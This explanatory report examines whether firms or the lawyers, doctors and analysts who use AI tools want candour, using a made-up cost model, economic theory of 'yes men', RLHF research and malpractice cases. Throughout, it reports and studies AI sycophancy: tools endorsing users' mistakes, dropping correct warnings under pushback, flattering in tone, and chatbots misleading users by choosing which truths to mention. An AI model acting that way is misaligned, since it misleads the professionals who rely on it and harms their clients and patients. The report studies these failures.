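# Who wants candid AI: the firm that buys it or the professional who uses it

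## The buyer, the user and what candour means

Law firms, hospitals, banks and consultancies now give their staff AI tools for research, drafting and checking work. Most of these tools run on large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose. The buyer, or firm, is the organisation that chooses and pays for the tool, even if it is a hospital. The user, or professional, is the lawyer, clinician or analyst who works with it every day. Vendors, the companies that build or sell the tools, have to satisfy both, but the two may want different things. For example, they may disagree about candour, which here means whether the tool contradicts the professional when the professional seems to be wrong.

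Suppose that a law firm licenses a drafting assistant for its lawyers. An associate pastes in a memo that a partner wants by six that evening and asks for tidier prose. The memo advises a client who is about to buy a company that the company's main supply contract will survive the sale. The assistant returns the tidied memo with a note saying, with about 80% confidence, that clause 14 appears to let the supplier end the contract on a change of control, which would make the memo's main conclusion wrong.

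A note like this is a flag. It is a false flag if the associate read the contract correctly, for example because a later amendment deleted clause 14. If she keeps her conclusion despite the note, that is an override. The heed rate is the share of correct flags that professionals act on.

The firm has good reason to welcome the flag. A client who closes the deal on bad advice may sue or leave, and either would cost the firm far more than an hour of the associate's time. The associate has reasons to welcome it too, since nobody wants to be the lawyer who missed clause 14. But she has to spend that hour going back through the contract, perhaps tell the partner that the memo will be late and why, and then do it again next week for a flag that may well be false. Firms can resent flags too, if enough of them are false and the client won't pay for the time spent checking them.

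### Candour, sycophancy and manners

A candid AI tool tells users when it judges them to be wrong, states its actual confidence, and does not change its answer to please them. Confidence is the easiest of these to neglect. If a tool raises every doubt in the same alarmed tone, an associate reviewing a contract cannot tell a doubt it holds with 80% confidence from one it holds with 10%, and she will soon treat them alike. If she replies that she is sure the contract is fine, without giving a reason, and the tool withdraws its note, it has stopped being candid.

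Sycophancy is an AI's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy. Agreeing with a user who is right is therefore not sycophantic. Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo, researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, distinguish two kinds, as LaMontagne explains in *AI Sycophancy*. In numerical sycophancy, the content of the answer shifts away from the facts and towards what the user believes. In verbal sycophancy, a flattering or reassuring tone makes the user feel good about the answer, whether or not it is right.

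Sycophancy of content, unlike sycophancy of tone, can be put in numbers. Suppose an analyst values a company at 120 million. A tool given only the accounts would value it at 90 million, but when it is also given the analyst's figure, it answers 110 million. The answer has moved 20 of the 30 million between the two figures, or two thirds of the way to hers. Not all of that movement is necessarily sycophantic. The analyst may have met the management and know things that are missing from the accounts, in which case her figure is evidence and a good tool should give it some weight. Sycophancy is the movement beyond what that evidence justifies. The cleanest way to find it is to take cases with a known answer, state a wrong belief, and see how much worse the tool's answer becomes. A tool that praised the analyst's thorough work but still answered 90 million would be sycophantic only in tone.

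A wrong valuation costs the firm money, so the firm cares mainly about the content of what the tool says. The professional has to put up with its tone forty times a day. A tool that said the same things pleasantly might suit both, provided the pleasantness did not obscure the problems it flagged.

Candour has no fixed manner, then, and bluntness is a poor guide to it. "Fine, send it" is blunt, but as a verdict on the associate's memo it is sycophantic, because it gives her the answer she was hoping for and leaves clause 14 as it was. A blunt tool can also be confidently wrong, or present a 55% hunch as a certainty. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, describe a subtler case, in which a user writes that they think they did something wrong and the model disagrees. The reply contradicts the user but gives them the comfort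 they wanted. Cheng and colleagues call this social sycophancy, the affirmation of the person (their actions, their self-image) rather than of a claim they make. In a professional setting, a doctor might ask whether she ought to have ordered the scan, and the tool might assure her that anyone would have done the same.

Candour does not require bluntness either. "You may have a reason for this reading, but clause 14 looks like a termination right, and it would be worth checking before the memo goes out" is polite, even deferential, and still gives the associate what she needs. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the AI's reply sounded human or machine-like, and they report that sycophancy affected readers' judgements in both styles. Those readers were judging hypothetical quarrels between people, which is quite different from reviewing a contract. Still, the result fits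 the distinction between candour and bluntness, since affirmation worked even when the delivery was flat and mechanical.

How an AI flags a problem probably affects whether anyone heeds the warning. Raux compares a kindly worded answer to advice from a friend, which some people take better but which can also backfire. His group is now running experiments on when each happens.

A candid flag helps only if the professional gives it the right weight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong, or to miss a problem because the machine did not raise it. Under-reliance is giving AI advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. One cause is alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring alerts after receiving too many. Trained professionals make both errors. NBC News asked doctors who use a medical AI service how often they open the sources it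 cites, and most said they do so only when a result is unexpected, according to a summary carried by SoylentNews. That habit will catch some strange errors, but it will let through a wrong answer that matches what the doctor already thought, which is the answer a sycophantic tool would supply.

### Who picks the tool

How much the firm's or the professional's preference counts depends on who chose the tool. A professional comes to use AI at work in one of three ways: the firm buys a licence, the professional takes up a tool alone, or the professional uses a personal account without the firm's approval. ITPro's *Workers are so keen on using AI at work* reports a Deloitte survey of British workers of all kinds, not only professionals. It found that 46% used free tools at work, 34% used outside tools that their employer paid for, 17% used tools built in-house, and 17% paid for at least one tool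 themselves. These groups overlap. The survey also found that 31% used generative AI without their employer's knowledge.

The buyer and the user are furthest apart when a firm buys the licences. Harvey, the best-known vendor in law, launched in 2022 and describes its market as law firms, in-house legal teams and professional services firms (Harvey, 2026). Ambrogi (2026), in *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*, reports figures that its co-founder Winston Weinberg gave in September 2026: more than 3,000 customers, including 80% of the top 100 law firms, and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue. These are the company's own figures, published on the day it announced new funding. In general office software, Microsoft sells its Copilot assistant by the seat. Judson Althoff, who runs the company's commercial business, told investors late in 2026 that Volkswagen was deploying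 300,000 seats and that deployments of 50,000 or more had increased eightfold in a year, according to MarketBeat, in *Microsoft's Copilot Daily Users Surge 5-Fold as Outage Hits Cloud Metric*. Whoever buys 300,000 seats will read a very small share of the answers. Users still have some choice, because Copilot lets them pick a model from OpenAI or Anthropic for harder tasks.

Smaller organisations are some way behind. In a survey by 8am, a legal software company, 46% of law firms had adopted general-purpose AI tools and 34% had adopted legal-specific ones. Among firms with more than 20 lawyers, 58% had general-purpose tools. LawSites reported these figures in March in *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026), under a headline about firms trailing their own lawyers. The publisher and software company Thomson Reuters found a similar gap across law, tax,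 risk and government in its *2026 AI in Professional Services Report* (2026). 40% of respondents said their organisation used generative AI, up from 22% a year before, while more than half of professionals used it personally.

Medicine has the clearest example of a tool that professionals adopt on their own. OpenEvidence is a search service that answers clinical questions in prose, with citations to medical journals. The company says the service is free to doctors and supported by advertising, and NBC found that many of the advertisers are pharmaceutical and medical device companies. The company also says it reaches 65% of American doctors, a claim that Exame repeated in October in *OpenEvidence* (2026) while noting that nobody independent has measured it. The service received more than 42 million queries in September 2026. That figure is not directly comparable with the 18 million "clinical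 consultations" the company counted in December 2025, because a single consultation can involve several queries. Both figures are largely American, since OpenEvidence withdrew from the European Union and the United Kingdom this year, citing the EU's AI Act, according to Avvenire in *Tutte i nodi di OpenEvidence* (2026). In April, OpenAI also began offering ChatGPT to physicians for free, as EMARKETER noted in *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*.

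Doctors choose a tool of this kind but advertisers pay for it, so the hospital is not the buyer. Avvenire puts the expected advertising revenue at $400 million to $500 million for the year, which buys access to doctors who keep coming back. OpenEvidence (2026) presents this as a strength, describing adoption as a choice that clinicians make independently, hundreds of thousands of times a day. The arrangement rewards a vendor for challenging doctors if they like being challenged, but if they don't, there is no hospital in a position to insist on it. The distinction between buyer and user is becoming less clear, however, because hospitals have begun to follow their doctors. Mount Sinai in New York put the service inside its electronic patient records, using an institutional version that is also free, and NYU Langone did the same after its clinicians were already using the tool on their own.

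Personal accounts without approval are the hardest of the three to count, since the people who use them have reason to keep quiet. Thomson Reuters' *Future of Professionals Report 2026* (2026) puts the share of professionals who use them at 34%, based on a survey of 1,816 professionals in 62 countries in March and April. The share is 41% among those who think their organisation is moving too slowly on AI. LexisNexis' *Future of Work Report 2026* (2026) gives 53% of 1,400 professionals, with 55% paying for their own tools. Access Legal's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (2026) gives 59% for client work specifically among British lawyers and paralegals, from a sample of 200 legal professionals.

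Much of the spread comes from differences in the questions asked. In the LexisNexis survey, 28% had no AI policy, so "without approval" may often mean that there was no approval process. All three companies also sell approved alternatives, and a high figure helps them do so. In *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* (2026), the trade site Artificial Lawyer doubts that the practice is common for client work at major firms and large in-house teams, because lawyers caught doing it would be fired at once. That is plausible for the largest firms, though the threat of dismissal would also discourage lawyers from admitting it to a journalist. It seems fair to estimate that about a third of professionals use unapproved AI for some of their work, but it is unclear how much of that involves client matters at large firms.

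The reasons professionals use their own accounts are only partly known. *79% of workers have entered sensitive info like logins into AI*, published by Boston 25 News, reports a survey of 1,005 workers at large American companies by Zapier, which sells workplace automation software. Of those who used personal accounts for work, 53% preferred the interface or experience of their own tools, 39% found it too slow or difficult to get a tool from their employer, and 33% said that their employer's tools did not fit their needs. "Experience" could mean speed, layout or an assistant that argues less. Whatever the reason, a professional who dislikes the candour of the firm's tool can switch to a personal one, and the firm cannot see which one they used to review a memo.

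In a sole practice, the buyer and the user are the same person. The lawyer who pays for the subscription is the one the tool contradicts, and she bears the consequences of both a missed clause and a lost hour. Such practices are a sizeable part of the market. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) reviewed recent surveys and found high adoption among solo and small law firms. She may still prefer an agreeable tool late in the day and regret it months later, but that conflict is between her own preferences. Some people in this position want a tool that challenges them. The New York Times (2026) spoke to doctors in small and rural practices, among them Ben Long of Corinth, Mississippi, who counts himself an AI sceptic and began by using OpenEvidence to look up facts. He now treats it as a consultant, and values it because it challenges his assumptions and makes him consider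 "why you might be wrong".

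## When a candid tool pays for the firm but not for the professional

Outside a sole practice, the firm and its clients bear most of the loss from a missed clause, while the associate spends the hour checking a flag. This difference alone does not make the firm and the associate want different tools. If flags were rarely false and took a minute to check, an associate with even a small stake in the outcome would want them. The model below illustrates how large that stake has to be and what else matters. It was devised for this report, and all its figures are made up.

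### A model of one case

The model compares a candid tool with one that never disagrees, over a single case such as a memo or a diagnosis. The tool that never disagrees is the baseline, so a positive gain means a party is better off with the candid tool.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| e | chance that the professional is wrong | 5% |
| d | share of her errors that the tool flags | 60% |
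| f | share of her correct judgements that the tool falsely flags | 10% |
| h | heed rate | 50% |
| L | loss from an uncorrected error | $10,000 |
| s | share of L that the professional bears | 5% |
| r | share of L that the firm bears | 60% |
| c | cost of one flag to the professional | $100 |
| k | cost of one flag to the firm | $50 |

Clients, patients or insurers bear the remaining 35% of the loss. The gains are:

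Professional's gain = s·e·d·h·L − c·(e·d + (1−e)·f)

Firm's gain = r·e·d·h·L − k·(e·d + (1−e)·f)

The product e·d·h is the chance that the professional is wrong, the tool flags the error and she acts on the flag. Multiplying it by L gives the average loss the candid tool prevents per case, and s and r are the professional's and the firm's shares of that saving. The bracket is the average number of flags per case, made up of e·d correct flags and (1−e)·f false ones. Every flag, correct or not, costs the professional c and the firm k.

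For the professional, s covers the consequences she faces personally when an error comes to light, such as a smaller bonus or a disciplinary hearing, and c covers her time and the awkward message to the partner. For the firm, k is mostly delay and hours it cannot bill. The split between s and r varies widely by profession, as the next section shows.

In an example with a thousand cases, the professional is wrong in 50. The tool flags 30 of those errors and she corrects 15, which prevents $150,000 of loss. She saves $7,500, her 5% share of that loss, and the firm saves $90,000, its 60% share. But the tool also raises 95 false flags, and all 125 flags together cost her $12,500 and the firm $6,250. She is left $5,000 worse off, or $5 a case, while the firm is $83,750 better off, or $83.75 a case.

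### What drives the two apart

If the vendor cuts the false-flag rate from 10% to 2% and changes nothing else, the thousand cases produce 19 false flags instead of 95. Her costs fall to $4,900, and she gains $2.60 a case. She breaks even at a false-flag rate of about 4.7%. The firm's gain barely changes, from $83.75 to $87.55. A vendor that listened only to the buyer would have little reason to reduce false flags, even though their rate determines whether the user wants the tool.

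Her share of the loss, s, matters just as much. With the original 10% false-flag rate, the tool prevents $150 of loss per case and she needs $12.50 of that to cover her costs, so she breaks even when s is 12.5/150, or about 8.3%. The gap between 5% and 8.3% is small, and few professionals could state their own share that precisely.

The firm's gain also depends on whether the professional acts on the tool's flags. If she ignores every flag, the tool prevents no loss and costs her $12.50 a case and the firm $6.25. The firm comes out ahead once she heeds about 3.5% of flags, but at s = 5% she must heed about 83% to come out ahead herself. Heed rates measured in clinics, discussed later, therefore matter as much to a buyer as the tool's accuracy.

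Flags are worth having for either party if the average loss a flag prevents exceeds that party's cost per flag divided by its share of each error's loss. In the original example, 30 of the 125 flags are correct, or 24%, and the professional heeds half of those, so the average flag prevents $1,200 of loss (24% × 50% × $10,000). Her threshold, c/s, is $100 divided by 5%, or $2,000, while the firm's, k/r, is $50 divided by 60%, or about $83. The two want different tools whenever the average flag prevents a loss between these thresholds. The range is wide because each flag costs her twice as much as it costs the firm, and she bears a twelfth as much of each error. If c/s and k/r were equal, the two would agree about every tool.

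A candid tool can also pay for the professional but not for the firm. If she bore 20% of the loss and the firm only 2%, because clients and insurers carried the rest, she would gain $17.50 a case and the firm would lose $3.25.

The conflict is worse when the professional is more skilled. If a colleague who is wrong in only 1% of cases uses the same tool, just 6 of every 105 flags are correct. She loses $9 a case, compared with $5 for the weaker professional, while the firm still gains $12.75. Experts who complain about a candid tool may therefore be right about its value to them.

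The firm could cover the difference out of its gain. If it credited her with $40 for each flag, for instance by counting some of the checking time towards her targets, she would break even and the firm would still gain $78.75 a case.

### What the model leaves out

The professional's loss depends on the assumption that a flag costs her $100 whether or not she acts on it. Suppose instead that she checks half the flags, both correct and false, and dismisses the rest at no cost. She still corrects 15 errors per thousand cases but pays for half as many checks, so her loss of $5 becomes a gain of $1.25. The loss returns if each dismissal costs her more than $20, which is three minutes of her time at $400 an hour. The conflict therefore depends partly on how easily she can dismiss a flag, and a firm that requires written reasons for every override makes its tool less attractive to her.

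The model also assumes that a false flag only wastes time, but professionals sometimes abandon a correct judgement because of one. If the professional did that for about 15% of false flags, and each new error cost $10,000, the tool would create roughly 14 errors for every 15 it corrected, and the firm's whole gain would disappear.

Repeated use changes the inputs. With 95 false flags for every 30 correct ones, alert fatigue is likely, so f and h are probably not independent, and cutting false flags should help more than the formulas suggest. She may also learn from the correct flags and make fewer mistakes, which is good for her career and the firm but leaves the tool with less to catch. Pride can raise or lower c. Embarrassment may push c far above $100 when a partner also sees the flag, while c might be below zero for Ben Long, the Mississippi doctor who values being challenged.

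Finally, a tool that never disagrees may be worse than a neutral baseline. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated a perfectly rational, initially undecided user who spends 100 rounds discussing a claim with a chatbot. In each round the chatbot draws two pieces of evidence and, when sycophantic, offers whatever best supports the opinion the user just expressed. When it did this in every round and could invent evidence, about half the simulated users became at least 99% sure of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true evidence lowered the rate but did not remove the effect, because it could still mislead users by choosing which truths to mention.

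Those simulated users know only what the chatbot tells them, while a lawyer with the contract in front of her has much more information. Still, a legal research tool that cites only real cases could mislead her by its choice of cases. If a tool's agreement makes professionals more confident in their mistakes, the candid tool is worth more to both the firm and the professional than the formulas show.

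### Prendergast's yes men

The model takes d and f as given, but they result from how the vendor trains the tool, and training can also produce a tool that agrees with its user. Employees can behave the same way. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that employees have a reason to echo their supervisors when the firm rewards them on the supervisor's subjective judgement, even if nobody enjoys flattery.

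*Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, describes a manager who needs an estimate of some number X, such as the value of a company. An employee can produce an estimate S, which gets more accurate the harder he works. The manager has a rougher estimate of her own, B, and nobody will ever learn the true value of X. She wants to reward effort, but she can only judge it by how close S comes to B. This test is reasonable up to a point, because S and B both estimate X and careful work tends to bring them closer together.

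The problem arises when the employee can find out something about B. Suppose his own analysis points to 90 million and he hears that the manager expects 120 million. If his bonus depends on how close his report is to her figure, he does best to report something near 120 million. The manager reads this as confirmation, although she has learned almost nothing. Any time he spent finding out her opinion also left him less time for the company's accounts.

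Some movement towards the manager's view is legitimate. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person cannot ignore the information in someone else's instruction, even when his own evidence contradicts it. The yes man, like a sycophantic tool, moves further than the evidence justifies. Kim and Ryu also describe the opposite distortion, in which an employee who alone knows how good his information is may defy an instruction so that others think he is able. A vendor would face a similar temptation if buyers judged its tool by the number of problems it found, and giving in to it would raise f in the model.

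Prendergast's manager can drop the bonus and pay a flat salary, which removes the employee's reason to shade his report but also gives him less reason to work hard. Prendergast concludes that firms may do well to give up incentive pay for the sake of honesty, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decision-making more centralised. A manager who cannot trust her subordinates' reports has less reason to delegate to them. In a later survey, Prendergast (1999) makes the broader point that contracts cannot specify everything that matters about an employee's work, so incentives can produce dysfunctional behaviour.

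Other economists have challenged the theory. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed "integrity contract" can secure both effort and truthful reports. On their account, yes men result from poor contracts, and firms can avoid having them by writing better ones. Block (2001), in *Comment on Canice Prendergast's A Theory of "Yes Men"*, objects that private firms that rely on yes men lose money and tend to go bankrupt, so the real problem lies in government.

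Block's argument ought to apply to firms that buy agreeable AI tools. In the model, such a firm would gain $83.75 a case by switching to a candid tool, but it has to notice the loss first. A memo with an unflagged error looks the same as a correct one until the supplier ends the contract, which may happen years later or never.

### From the manager's bonus to the user's approval

In the AI version of the theory, the professional corresponds to the manager, the tool to the employee, and training scores to the bonus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model called the reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and training then shifts the language model towards answers that score well. If these people prefer answers that match what the user already thinks, training rewards closeness to the user's opinion, as the bonus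 rewarded closeness to B.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. In their idealised version of training, the new probability of each answer is proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(βr), where e is now the mathematical constant 2.718, r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher rewards. If an untrained model endorses a user's mistake in 30% of its answers, every endorsing answer earns one point more reward than every correcting one, and β is 1, the trained model endorses the mistake 54% of the time (0.3 × 2.718 / (0.3 × 2.718 + 0.7)). If endorsing answers earned one point less, the share would fall to about 14%. A model that almost never endorsed the mistake before training would hardly change in either case.

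Training on human preferences does not have to produce a model that just agrees with the user. It depends on what the raters reward. To see what they reward in practice, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. When the researchers picked the best-scoring of several answers, agreement with the mistake rose on the prompts where endorsement had scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

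They also suggest, but have not tested, that the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because a rater who shares the user's mistake will tend to prefer the answer that repeats it. This case is the closest match to Prendergast's manager, who grades the employee's estimate against her own. It also fits a thumbs-up button well, since users rate answers to their own prompts.

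*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that added such a signal, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it liked it, and OpenAI launched it. The company began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout finished. Because several changes went in at once, the episode cannot show how much the ratings alone contributed.

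A vendor that uses approval to compare finished products faces a similar problem. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version. In a separate test, a simulated user pressed the model for a wrong answer. The version told to put accuracy before agreement kept or reached the right answer 82% of the time, against 60% for the model with no special instructions. But people rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version at 3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the uninstructed model. Making the model more sycophantic than its default did not significantly raise its ratings, so approval seems to level off as agreement increases. The participants were not professionals judging work in their own field, and the instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have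 disliked the tone more than the disagreement.

### Where the parallel fails

Prendergast's employee agrees with his manager deliberately. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes human sycophancy as deliberate and goal-directed, and AI sycophancy as a product of a system's architecture, training data and optimisation. A manager can promise an employee that dissent won't hurt his career, but to make a tool more candid the vendor has to change its training or instructions, which affects every user at once.

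Training also pools the preferences of many people, whereas a yes man studies one manager. A lawyer who hates flattery may get an agreeable tool because strangers rated agreeable answers highly, even if nobody at her firm rated any.

Prendergast's manager uses a flawed test because the employee may not work without it. Software needs no such incentive, so a vendor gives up less by dropping approval as a reward. It does give up something, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Vendors can also train on cases with known answers, which Prendergast's manager cannot do. In medicine, a biopsy may settle the question, but a court may never rule on an ambiguous clause, and then the vendor is in nearly as bad a position as the manager.

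The same gap limits the remedy that Shapira and colleagues propose. They would subtract points from answers that endorse a false belief, just enough to stop training from making the model more agreeable. Their proof concerns an idealised training process, and they have not tested the full method. To apply it, a vendor needs to detect agreement reliably and know which of the users' beliefs are false.

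Prendergast's theory also involves two people, an employee and a manager who stands in for the firm. An AI tool at work has three parties around it, and the professional's judgement of the tool may differ from the firm's. Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's model is closer to this situation because it includes a worker, a manager and the firm that employs them both. In their model, the worker makes himself attractive to the manager by conforming to the manager's opinions.

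A user's ability to walk away can also make advice less candid. Che, Dessein and Kartik (2013), in *Pandering to Persuade*, study an adviser who shares the decision-maker's preferences except that he gives no weight to her outside option. When that option is moderately attractive, he steers her towards proposals that look better, even if both of them would be better off with another. The professional's outside option is her personal account, so a vendor that fears losing her to it has a reason to offer advice she will readily accept.

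The last difference is that a professional, unlike a manager, can start again with a tool that has not seen her opinion. Overcoming Bias notes that the manager in the theory ought to hide her opinion until the employee has reported, and finds it odd that real managers of yes men usually make theirs known. One explanation it offers is that their own managers will judge them by whether their subordinates agree with them. A professional who uses an AI tool reveals her opinion without meaning to, because it is in the memo she pastes in. But if the associate uploads only the supply contract in a new session and asks what happens on a change of control, the tool cannot echo her conclusion.

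## Who bears the cost of an error and of a recorded disagreement

The conflict in the example above arises only if the professional bears less than about 8.3% of the loss from an uncorrected error. Her share is probably that small in many jobs. But judges have begun to fine lawyers personally for errors that came from AI tools, and in medicine, a record that a doctor ignored a flag can increase her loss from the error.

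### Fines, dismissals and refunds

In December 2025 a judge in Chicago fined the law firm Goldberg Segalla $49,500 over a motion that cited a nonexistent case, and fined the lawyer who had signed it $10,000, according to ABA Journal's *Lawyer, law firm sanctioned for citing fake case in lead poisoning lawsuit*. Another lawyer at the firm had used ChatGPT and failed to check the result. The judge did not fine her, but the firm had already fired her. The signer paid 17% of the fines, twice the break-even share in the model. His share of the whole loss was smaller, because the firm also lost staff time and reputation.

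Other judges have divided the penalties differently. In July 2025 a bankruptcy judge in Illinois imposed $5,500 "jointly and severally" on a lawyer and his firm, so either can be made to pay all of it, according to Mealey's *Bankruptcy Judge Imposes $5,500 Sanction For Fake AI Cites* (2025). In a New York trademark case, a lawyer filed invented citations three times, twice after the judge had demanded an explanation for the first. The judge entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost the case. In October 2026 she also ordered the lawyer personally to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026).

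A firm can reimburse a lawyer's fine, but the lawyer bears any professional discipline herself because she holds the licence. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You’re Out* describes another New York case, in which the judge referred a lawyer to the court's Grievance Committee. The referral rested mainly on other misconduct, such as letting other people file papers under his login, and the obvious AI drafting served as evidence that he had not supervised them. Taking responsibility can help a lawyer avoid sanctions. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken conduct rules over one brief with fake citations but sanctioned only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility anyway.

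These cases probably overstate the professional's share in ordinary work. An opponent can discover an invented citation in minutes and has an incentive to tell the judge. But nobody is looking for the mistake about clause 14 in the associate's memo, and if the client sues years later, it will sue the firm rather than the associate.

Consulting looks more like the model. In October 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report after an academic found that it cited works that did not exist. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the refund comes out of the firm's revenue. The people who wrote the report may have received worse appraisals or lost promotions, but a firm has little reason to publish that.

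### Doctors and their insurers

American doctors bear less of the financial cost of their errors than American lawyers do. A hospital is generally liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs, and malpractice insurance, which the employer often buys, pays most settlements and awards. Legal limits on damages can reduce the doctor's share further, leaving the patient to bear the difference. In a case that didn't involve AI, a patient sued a Toledo radiology practice and one of its radiologists over a missed blood clot, and a state cap on damages shielded the radiologist from a $5 million jury award, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologist dodges $5M malpractice verdict* (2026).

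But insurance does not cover every consequence of a malpractice claim. When an insurer or hospital makes a malpractice payment on a named doctor's behalf, it must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal database that American hospitals check before letting a doctor practise. Doctors also fear being sued. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast imaging specialists named this fear as a source of stress, the third most common answer.

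Under the model, a radiologist who expects to bear a large share of the loss should want a candid tool more. But this assumes that an uncorrected error costs the same whether or not the tool flagged it, which may be false in a lawsuit.

### When the AI was right

A flag is evidence that the professional was warned. In the New York trademark case, the judge could sanction the lawyer only if she found that he had acted in bad faith, and she concluded that he knew his citations were unsound or had consciously avoided finding out. Similarly, according to Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply*, the Chicago judge thought the most serious part of the case was the lawyers' conduct after they had had time to find and disclose the errors.

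Opponents and judges gave those warnings, but a note from an AI tool, saved with its time and confidence level, could serve the same purpose. If the associate dismisses the note about clause 14 and it proves correct, she cannot claim that the problem never appeared on her screen, as she could if the tool had not flagged it. In radiology, some institutions already keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images themselves, according to *Radiologist burnout*.

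Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues tested how much such a record matters in an experiment that NEJM AI published in June 2025. They gave more than 1,300 members of the public two invented malpractice cases to judge as jurors. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One left AI out, and the other four varied whether the AI had found the abnormality and whether the jurors learned how often it was wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain bleed:

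| What the jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, with its error rate stated | about 33% |
| AI found the bleed, radiologist did not | nearly 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI clears that do contain a problem.

On these figures, a radiologist who misses a bleed is much better off in court if the AI missed it too. But a candid tool also prevents some lawsuits, because she will act on some of its flags. Suppose that 100 errors would each lead to a trial if nobody corrected them. With a tool that always agrees with her, she loses about 50 of the trials. With a tool that flags all 100 errors, she loses 75% of the trials over the errors she leaves uncorrected, which comes to 37 or 38 trials if she heeds half the flags. She loses fewer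 trials with the candid tool as long as she heeds more than a third of its correct flags.

That threshold assumes that a patient is equally likely to sue in either case. But a logged flag might well persuade a lawyer to take a case he would otherwise turn down. If it doubled the number of lawsuits, the doctor would need to heed two thirds of flags. Doctors who seldom heed flags therefore have a legal reason to prefer a silent tool.

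Bernstein says that jurors show more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts an AI when they know the AI makes mistakes. If so, false flags help a professional defend an override. When only 24% of flags are correct, as in the example above, the professional can argue that most flags are wrong. At the lower false-flag rate of 2%, 61% of flags would be correct, and an override would be harder to defend.

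The order of work also matters. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein's group with 282 participants, describes a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When he read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of the mock jurors sided with the patient. When he read it first without the AI and then again with it, 52.9% did, close to the 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed. The second reading seems to remove most of the penalty for disagreeing with the AI, but the hospital has to pay for the extra time. According to AJMC (2026), nobody knows whether it would help when the AI is the one that misses the problem.

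### When the record protects her

An AI's agreement can also protect a doctor. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated and extended a 2021 American experiment. Their participants were 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians, whom they included because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. All read about a doctor whose ovarian cancer patient came to harm. The hospital's AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

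Among the Americans, a doctor who accepted advice to give the standard dose scored 5.45, and one who rejected it scored 4.74. Part of that gap comes from the dose, because the doctor who rejected the advice also departed from standard care. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI. Whether the dose was standard or not, a doctor scored 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it than when it had recommended something else. The German physicians also rated accepting standard advice higher than rejecting it, at 6.03 against 5.31.

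A difference of 0.42 on a seven-point scale is modest, and the ratings came from a single written scenario. Still, it gives the professional a reason other than vanity to value agreement. If the AI agreed with her, the log is evidence that she had support. A sycophantic tool would provide that evidence in nearly every case, but it would no longer help her if the patient's lawyer showed the jury that the tool agreed with almost everyone.

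*Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who read scans remotely with an AI that looks for brain bleeds. Of these, 32.3% were concerned about their legal position when they overrode the AI, and 30.8% said that frequent false alerts made them second-guess their own decisions. This second-guessing could also harm patients if it leads some radiologists to give up a correct reading to be safe.

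*Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* evaluated software that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service. Some radiologists were wary of disagreeing with the software at first, but they soon became comfortable overriding it and decided that liability would be no more of an issue than before. One pointed out that they could see the patient's history and earlier images, which the software could not. It may also help that the health service pays negligence claims over its hospital staff's work, whereas many American radiologists have to think about their own insurance.

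### What the firm's own log can cost it

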